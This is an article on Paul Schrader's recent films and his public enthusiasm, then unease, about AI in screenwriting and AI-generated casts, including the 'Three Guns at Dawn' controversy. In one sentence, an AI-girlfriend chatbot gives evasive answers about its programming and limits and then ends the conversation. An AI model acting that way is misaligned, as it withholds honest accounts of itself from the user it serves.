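Schrader made "First Reformed" in twenty days for about $3.5 million. It grossed about $4 million worldwide, but cinemas keep a large part of ticket sales, so that alone could not have repaid the cost. The critical response mattered more to his career. On Rotten Tomatoes, 94 per cent of 254 reviews are favourable. Peter Bradshaw of The Guardian, one of its less enthusiastic admirers, found its severity refreshing but did not call it a masterpiece. At 72, Schrader received his first Oscar nomination, for the screenplay, but did not win.

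El Contraplano treats "First Reformed" as the start of an unexpected second peak, in which Schrader pared his work down to essentials. He had found a kind of film he could make cheaply and in his own way, and festivals wanted more of it. He has since taken every new film except "Oh, Canada" to Venice, according to nss magazine's *Paul Schrader persists with tormented men in "The Basics of Philosophy"* (2026).

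### "The Card Counter" and "Master Gardener"

Schrader groups "First Reformed" with his next two films as a loose trilogy. Each follows a man with a diary, a strict routine and a guilty past, and each pairs a private wrong with a public one. In "The Card Counter" (2021), the public wrong is the American torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Oscar Isaac plays William Tell, a former guard there who learned to count cards in military prison and now drifts between casinos, winning modestly to avoid notice. He covers the furniture of every motel room in white sheets, making the room as bare as Toller's.

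Tell tries to talk a young man out of murdering the officer who trained the torturers, and fails. He then goes after the officer himself, and the camera stays in an empty room while the audience hears the violence next door. Tell returns to prison, where he and the woman who had backed his gambling press their fingertips to the glass between them. Schrader holds the shot as the credits run, supplying the still image that "First Reformed" lacks. Earlier, he breaks the calm with memories of Abu Ghraib, shot through a lens so wide that the corridors seem to bend. The reviews were again strong.

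"Master Gardener" (2022) divided critics more. Its hero, Narvel Roth (Joel Edgerton), tends the grounds of a rich woman's estate and hides the racist tattoos from his past as a white-supremacist killer. His employer (Sigourney Weaver) asks him to train her great-niece Maya, who is mixed-race and much younger than he is, and the two fall in love. The diary and the routine are still there, but this hero ends the film at home, dancing with Maya on a porch. Schrader wanted to show that such a man could change. But Maya has to forgive a great deal very quickly, and the film spends much less time explaining why she does than it spends on his shame.

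### "Oh, Canada"

Schrader broke from the pattern with "Oh, Canada" (2024), which competed at Cannes. He adapted it from "Foregone", another novel by Russell Banks. Leonard Fife, a celebrated documentary maker who is dying in Montreal, agrees to a filmed interview with former students and insists that his wife listen. Fife became a hero to the Canadian left for refusing to fight in Vietnam, but now he wants to confess that he was mostly running away from women and a child.

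Fife speaks to a camera rather than writing in a diary, in front of people who want a different story from him, and no violence is building. The film isn't austere either, since it switches between colour and black and white and between frame shapes. Jacob Elordi plays Fife as a young man, but Richard Gere, who plays him in the present, sometimes walks through the same memories. The audience can generally trust what Travis and Toller report, even though they misunderstand themselves, but it often can't tell whether the events Fife describes happened, or whether they happened to him. Some reviewers found this uncertainty moving, while others were just confused.

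### "The Basics of Philosophy"

The man in a room returned in "The Basics of Philosophy", which premiered out of competition at Venice. *Schrader riscrive "Taxi Driver" (al contrario)* (2026), in il Giornale, dates the premiere to September 4, 2026. In his festival statement, on La Biennale di Venezia's page *The Basics of Philosophy*, Schrader calls the film the continuation of a story he has been writing since "Taxi Driver".

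John Jorissen (Jack Huston) teaches philosophy in the Midwest and is writing a book on Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch thinker. At his father's funeral he sees Miguel, the son of the family's former gardener. When Miguel was a boy, Jorissen taught him piano and molested him, and Jorissen's father paid Miguel's family to keep quiet. Jorissen starts to suspect that Spinoza's God would never pardon him. He buys a lethal drug, then asks his girlfriend, Becca, to marry him. Miguel tells her about the abuse, and Jorissen denies it.

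The film ends at the wedding. Miguel sits in a pew in the clothes he wore to the funeral, and Becca's adolescent son hands Jorissen the ring. In "American Gigolo" and "The Card Counter", a woman offers the hero love after he has lost everything. But Jorissen wins Becca by lying to her, and by marrying her he takes another boy into his care.

Reviews ranged from admiring to scathing. Peydró (2026), in *The Basics of Philosophy*, thought Schrader was at his best, and Mastandrea (2026), in *Festival di Venezia (2- 12 settembre 2026)*, praised him for staying faithful to the models he once analysed. Time Out's de Semlyen, in *Venice review*, called the film dreary and dated. Seitz (2026), in *Venice 2026*, thought it "might be the worst film" of Schrader's career. He singled out a fantasy scene in which Jorissen meets Spinoza in a park, in what looks like a shop-bought costume.

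The favourable and hostile critics often noticed the same faults. The Moveable Fest's *Venice Film Fest 2026 Review* (2026) is mostly positive, but it concedes that some dialogue is clunky and that the gay bar Jorissen visits seems stuck in the 1980s. Seitz also found the dialogue stilted and the treatment of Jorissen's sexuality backward. The two disagree about the black-and-white flashbacks, which are so overexposed that faces bleach out. Seitz thought them barely professional, whereas The Moveable Fest came to see the glare as representing a memory too bright to look at.

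The film also revived attention to a lawsuit. In April 2025, a former assistant alleged in court papers that Schrader had sexually assaulted and harassed her and had fired her for rejecting his advances, according to AP's *Ex-assistant says filmmaker Paul Schrader sexually assaulted her*. His lawyer, Philip Kessler, denied that Schrader had ever had or sought a sexual relationship with her. In a letter printed in TheWrap's *Paul Schrader Details Kissing Former Assistant in Letter Addressing Sexual Harassment Lawsuit*, Schrader acknowledged two kisses but called her accusations false and misleading. No outcome of the lawsuit appears to be public. In *'The Basics of Philosophy' Review*, Adlakha (2026) notes that Schrader wrote the script before the allegations became public, but could not watch the film without thinking of them.

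## What has he said about AI, and how does he plan to use it?

Schrader was using AI image software by May 2023, while he was planning "Oh, Canada". RealClearBooks' *A Conversation With Paul Schrader* (2023) describes him showing an interviewer a picture he had made by typing in "bald", "sick" and "Richard Gere". Gere later played the film's dying hero. Schrader became known as an AI enthusiast only in January 2025, when he wrote about the technology on Facebook.

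### The Facebook posts

On January 16, 2025, Schrader wrote that he had just realised AI was smarter than he was, with better ideas and more efficient ways to carry them out. He compared the moment to 1997, when the chess champion Garry Kasparov realised that IBM's computer Deep Blue was going to beat him. Later that day, in a post that Stanton (2025) quotes, Schrader said he had sent ChatGPT a script from some years earlier and asked for improvements. In five seconds, he wrote, it produced notes "as good or better than I've ever received from a film executive".

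The next day he asked ChatGPT for "an idea for Paul Schrader film" and then for ideas in the style of twelve other directors. TheWrap's *Paul Schrader 'Stunned' by ChatGPT's Movie Ideas* lists the directors, from F.W. Murnau and John Ford to Quentin Tarantino and David Lynch. Schrader thought every idea was good, original and "fleshed out". He asked why writers should spend months looking for an idea when AI could provide one in seconds.

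His praise for the notes is the easiest claim to believe. Other people had often rewritten his work, so his standard for comparison was probably not very high. But he named neither the script nor any of the suggestions. Evidence is mixed on script coverage, a related task in which a reader summarises and grades a screenplay. A producer writing in The Ankler found AI more valuable for coverage than for anything else. No Film School's *Screenwriter Paul Schrader Makes a Shocking AI Claim* reports that tests by the site and by Variety found AI coverage worse than a person's, and too generous. That generosity is a particular problem when writers judge notes on their own work.

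The claim about original ideas is weaker. JoBlo's *Paul Schrader supports writers using AI to get ideas* (2025) repeated his request and got a bleak story of isolation and redemption with an ambiguous ending. For Scorsese, ChatGPT suggested a cross between "Taxi Driver" and "Goodfellas". For Lynch, it suggested strange events in a small town in the Pacific Northwest, roughly the premise of his series "Twin Peaks". Schrader may have got better ideas, since a chatbot's answers vary, but his post contained only his verdict.

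Chess also has rules that decide who won, whereas Schrader was the only judge of these ideas. He wrote the requests and knew that a machine had produced the answers. He teaches his students to test an idea by telling it aloud to a listener, but he did not report doing this with any of these.

### "Just a tool"

Schrader's interest in AI soon spread from writing to other parts of film. In 2025 he wrote about the potential of AI film criticism, according to The A.V. Club's *Paul Schrader claims to have the "perfect script" for an AI-generated feature*. He also posted an AI image of himself embracing Yukio Mishima, the subject of his 1985 film, which had finally found a distributor in Japan.

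In October 2025 Schrader talked to Vanity Fair about AI-generated performers, screen characters whose face, body and voice come from software. The best known was Tilly Norwood, whose makers had promoted it as an actress. Schrader called AI "just a tool". In the passage quoted by 99 Jamz, he says that an author uses a code of letters and words to convey someone's reaction, while a "pixelator" could shape the reaction directly on a face. According to *Paul Schrader Has the "Perfect Script" to Make His Next Film* (Ruimy, 2025), he had a script that would be perfect to make entirely with AI, and he thought the first AI feature was only two years away.

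The comparison with an author leaves out what an actor contributes. Robert De Niro, for example, improvised the mirror speech in "Taxi Driver". A director who builds a performance from instructions has to think of such things himself or hope the software produces them by chance. Ganz reports in *'Taxi Driver' scribe Paul Schrader has 'perfect script' for AI feature film* that the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also objects to synthetic performers.

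His forecast was, if anything, cautious, since Screen Daily was already reporting on AI-made features in progress by June 2026. By then Schrader wanted more than a finished film. He said the breakthrough would be an AI protagonist, "not a hybrid", in a movie that makes money (Geo News, 2026).

### "The Collection Agency"

He set that test on May 28, 2026, in a keynote speech at AI on the Lot, a conference at the Amazon MGM studios in Culver City. More than 2,400 people attended. *Filmmaker Paul Schrader lets loose in zesty keynote at AI conference* (2026) gives the fullest account of the speech. Schrader said that when he announced the speech on Facebook, people reacted "as if I shot the family dog".

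Much of the speech concerned a treatment, or prose outline, that ChatGPT wrote when he asked it for a film idea in his own style. In it, a lonely man who once campaigned against pornography now works as a debt collector, and his life falls apart when he becomes obsessed with a younger woman who performs on a webcam. The keynote report gives the title as "The Collection Agency", while Welk's *Paul Schrader Reviews ChatGPT's Attempt at Writing a Paul Schrader Film* gives it as "The Collection Agent".

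Schrader read parts of it aloud. He expected people to call it "second-rate Schrader" if he sent it out, and he agreed. He added that it would be first-rate soon enough and was "already first-rate 'NCIS'", referring to the long-running television crime series. This judgement was more careful than those of January 2025, and the audience could hear some of the text for themselves. Its elements are easy to trace to his earlier films. "Hardcore" has the puritan drawn into the sex trade, and Schrader has been defining solitary men by their jobs since "Taxi Driver". He has returned to one story for fifty years, which makes him easier to imitate than most writers.

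Schrader was alarmed that ChatGPT had apparently read everything he had ever written "in a matter of a minute". More likely, the model had already learned from his scripts, and from decades of writing about them, during its training. He contrasted the seconds it took with the four to six months he needs to develop an idea. But he spends those months testing ideas and throwing most of them away, and nobody had yet put "The Collection Agency" through that process.

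Schrader was more cheerful about production. He described an AI-assisted project in which he could change a scene or an actor's appearance almost instantly, without calling anyone back or rebuilding a set. He asked why studios pay extras $180 a day, and feed and clothe them, when they look "so plastic anyway". He imagined audiences paying to care about an AI star that works around the clock without pay. When Albert Cheng, the head of AI at Amazon MGM Studios, expressed doubts about such stars, Schrader said Cheng was "just afraid".

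That month, Schrader wrote on Facebook that he had acquired an online AI girlfriend to learn how men and women interact through technology. According to The Washington Times (2026), when he asked the chatbot about its programming and the limits of what it could say, it gave evasive answers and then ended the conversation.

### "Three Guns at Dawn"

At the Venice festival in September 2026, where he was presenting "The Basics of Philosophy", Schrader announced a film with an entirely AI-generated cast. The A.V. Club's *Paul Schrader says he's ready to make an all-AI-"actor" movie* identifies it as "Three Guns at Dawn", about three brothers in South Central Los Angeles who are out to kill one another. Schrader told The Hollywood Reporter that he would build it around "AI-generated human prototypes rather than name actors".

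It is the last of three films he is planning. The first, "Non Compos Mentis", will apparently use human actors. The second, "The Doors of Perception", will include about fifteen minutes of AI-generated visions brought on by ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic drink. This is a more modest use of the technology, because viewers do not expect a hallucination to look real and the software does not have to generate a lead character.

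Schrader had written a version of "Three Guns at Dawn" by April 2023, when World of Reel quoted an interview in which he said he had written the script and wanted Antoine Fuqua, the director of "Training Day", to film it. In December, he said he wrote it "during the strike", as World of Reel (2023) reports, but the Hollywood writers' strike didn't begin until May 2. He may have revised the script during the strike.

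Of the three brothers, one is a corrupt policeman and another is a drug dealer. Schrader told The Hollywood Reporter that the third is a serial killer, but *'Taxi Driver' Writer Paul Schrader* (Giacomazzo, 2026) describes him as a serial sex offender, and Schrader used a similar description a few days after the announcement. He may have changed the character, or the character may be both. Schrader calls the film a noir, and Film Stories' *"AI came along, and I didn't need Black actors" says Paul Schrader* calls it a thriller, which is consistent because most noirs are thrillers.

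The brothers were originally Black. Fuqua sold the script to Netflix, with himself as producer, and thought Schrader should direct. Schrader feared people would accuse him of cultural appropriation, so he suggested sharing the job with a Black director. The Playlist's *'Three Guns At Dawn'* also reports this idea. Fuqua later left the project.

In Venice, Schrader told The Playlist why he had changed his plan (*Paul Schrader Says He Turned To AI*, 2026). He said that no Black actors wanted to be in a film with "no good Black people", and that the project more or less died. "But then AI came along," he said, "and I didn't need Black actors." The reaction was angry, as in Gizmodo's *Paul Schrader Would Rather Use AI Than Just Not Be Racist* and The A.V. Club's *Paul Schrader just going to let AI do his racist movie*.

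Schrader then gave MovieMaker a different explanation, which Giacomazzo quotes. He said he and Fuqua could have found Black actors, but not three "bankable" ones, meaning stars whose names would persuade investors to pay for the film. He still couldn't find three after making the brothers white. He said AI performers "need not be bankable".

Boots Riley, who directed "I Love Boosters", about three Black women who steal luxury goods, called Schrader's claim that Black actors would not play criminals "a f*cking lie". Schrader replied that Riley's "fun-loving shoplifters" were nothing like a corrupt policeman, a drug lord and a serial sexual predator. The parts are unpleasant, as he said, and famous actors may well have turned them down. But he had blamed Black actors in general, and his second explanation undercuts the first. If white stars would not sign up either, the difficulty was finding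 three stars of any race for this script.

Financing doesn't fully explain the decision either, because Schrader could have cast unknown actors and made the film cheaply, as he has done before. He said he was making it "not so much for the story" as because the technology fascinated him. He has not made clear whether the brothers will be Black again. If they are, Schrader, who is white and once wanted a Black colleague on the film, will be creating its Black characters without Black performers.

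### The parked BMW

Schrader sounded much less comfortable in an interview with The Guardian published on November 21, 2026. According to Singh's *Paul Schrader, the Man Who Wrote Taxi Driver, Asked AI to Write*, he told the newspaper that he had asked an AI for ten ideas for a Paul Schrader film. He thought half of them were good and three were as good as his own. He chose one, and the AI divided it into three acts and then into more than forty scenes. Then he asked for the opening scene.

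LiFO's *Ο Πολ Σρέιντερ ετοιμάζει νέα ταινία με AI* (2026) gives the scene in Greek. On a street at night, the moon comes out from the clouds and lights a BMW parked in front of a two-storey house. Schrader was struck by how brief the direction was. It had enough detail for a cameraman to light the car, and it ended about where he would have ended it. "I got scared. I walked away from the table," he said. LiFO's headline describes him as opening a monster's cage, and the article also reports that he fears AI will wipe out humanity.

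His reaction deserves some weight, because few people know better how a Schrader stage direction should read. Still, any competent screenwriter can write a short description of a car at night, so one such sentence is weak evidence of a personal voice. The ten ideas are harder to assess without seeing them. Singh observes that the cab in "Taxi Driver" and the BMW are both serviceable pieces of screenwriting, but Schrader can explain the origin of only the cab.

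### What happens when the judges don't know

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and AI imitations of fifty award-winning authors. Writers with graduate training in creative writing produced passages of up to 450 words, as did ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Readers then chose between a human passage and an AI one without being told which was which.

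The result depended on how the researchers prepared the AI. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), reports that 28 expert readers preferred the human writing in 82.7 per cent of comparisons when the AI worked only from a prompt containing instructions and examples. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on one author's complete works at a time, the experts preferred the AI in 62 per cent of cases. They favoured it even more strongly when asked which passage was closer to the author's style. Lay readers preferred AI writing overall.

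The experiment supports Schrader's fear for his voice more than his early enthusiasm. He typed requests into a chatbot, which is closer to the method the experts disliked, although the models available to him by late 2026 were stronger than those in the study. A fine-tuned model might imitate him even better. But the study's passages were short prose, and a screenplay has to sustain a story for a hundred pages.

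### Originality

In a comment on the January 2025 post, the producer Christian Becker, named in Movieguide's *This Director Advocates for AI in Hollywood*, objected that ChatGPT could imitate Schrader or Tarantino only because they had done their work first. He argued that if young writers relied on it, they would never find their own voices, and AI would have nothing new to learn from.

Schrader largely accepted the first half of this in his keynote. "AI does not create — it combines," he said, which is hard to reconcile with having called its ideas original. He also said that artists could be accused of doing the same, "but you still have to come up with something". Combining sources can't be the whole objection, since his own "Taxi Driver" and "First Reformed" both borrow heavily. But by his account, "Taxi Driver" also grew out of a problem in his life.

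He has said less about the next generation. A writer in The Berkeley Beacon, a student newspaper, responded to his question about the months spent looking for ideas by arguing that bad ideas teach writers what makes a good one. Schrader seems to assume much the same in his teaching, which starts with weeks of work on a personal problem. Yet in the keynote he said that if he ran a film school, he would begin by hiring "a bunch of techies", because old movies would not keep the students.

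### Jobs

Schrader expects AI to put people out of work, starting with musicians and then actors, and he tells those who want to stop it, "Those jobs are gone, babe". Boots Riley had already attacked Martin Scorsese in June 2026 for becoming an adviser to the AI company Black Forest Labs. In TheWrap's *Boots Riley Dresses Down Martin Scorsese for Endorsing AI Company*, Riley says that a trillion dollars of spending on generative AI has not yet changed film.

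Duke University reports that Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and that production jobs fell by over 35 per cent between October 2022 and February 2026. These figures do not show how much of the loss is due to AI, since the period includes the 2023 strikes and some production has moved elsewhere. The crew union, IATSE, accepts AI as a tool for its members as long as they do not lose their jobs to it. Schrader also calls AI a tool, but he values it partly because it lets him do without extras and stars.

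Even if Schrader is right that nobody can stop the change, he might still be wrong to help it along. Far Out's *Why are older directors so excited about AI?* objects that directors of his generation have nothing left to prove, while younger artists must compete with AI and also face accusations of having used it. Schrader said much the same in Culver City, telling the audience that he had little to fear at his age and that younger film-makers would have to "find another way".
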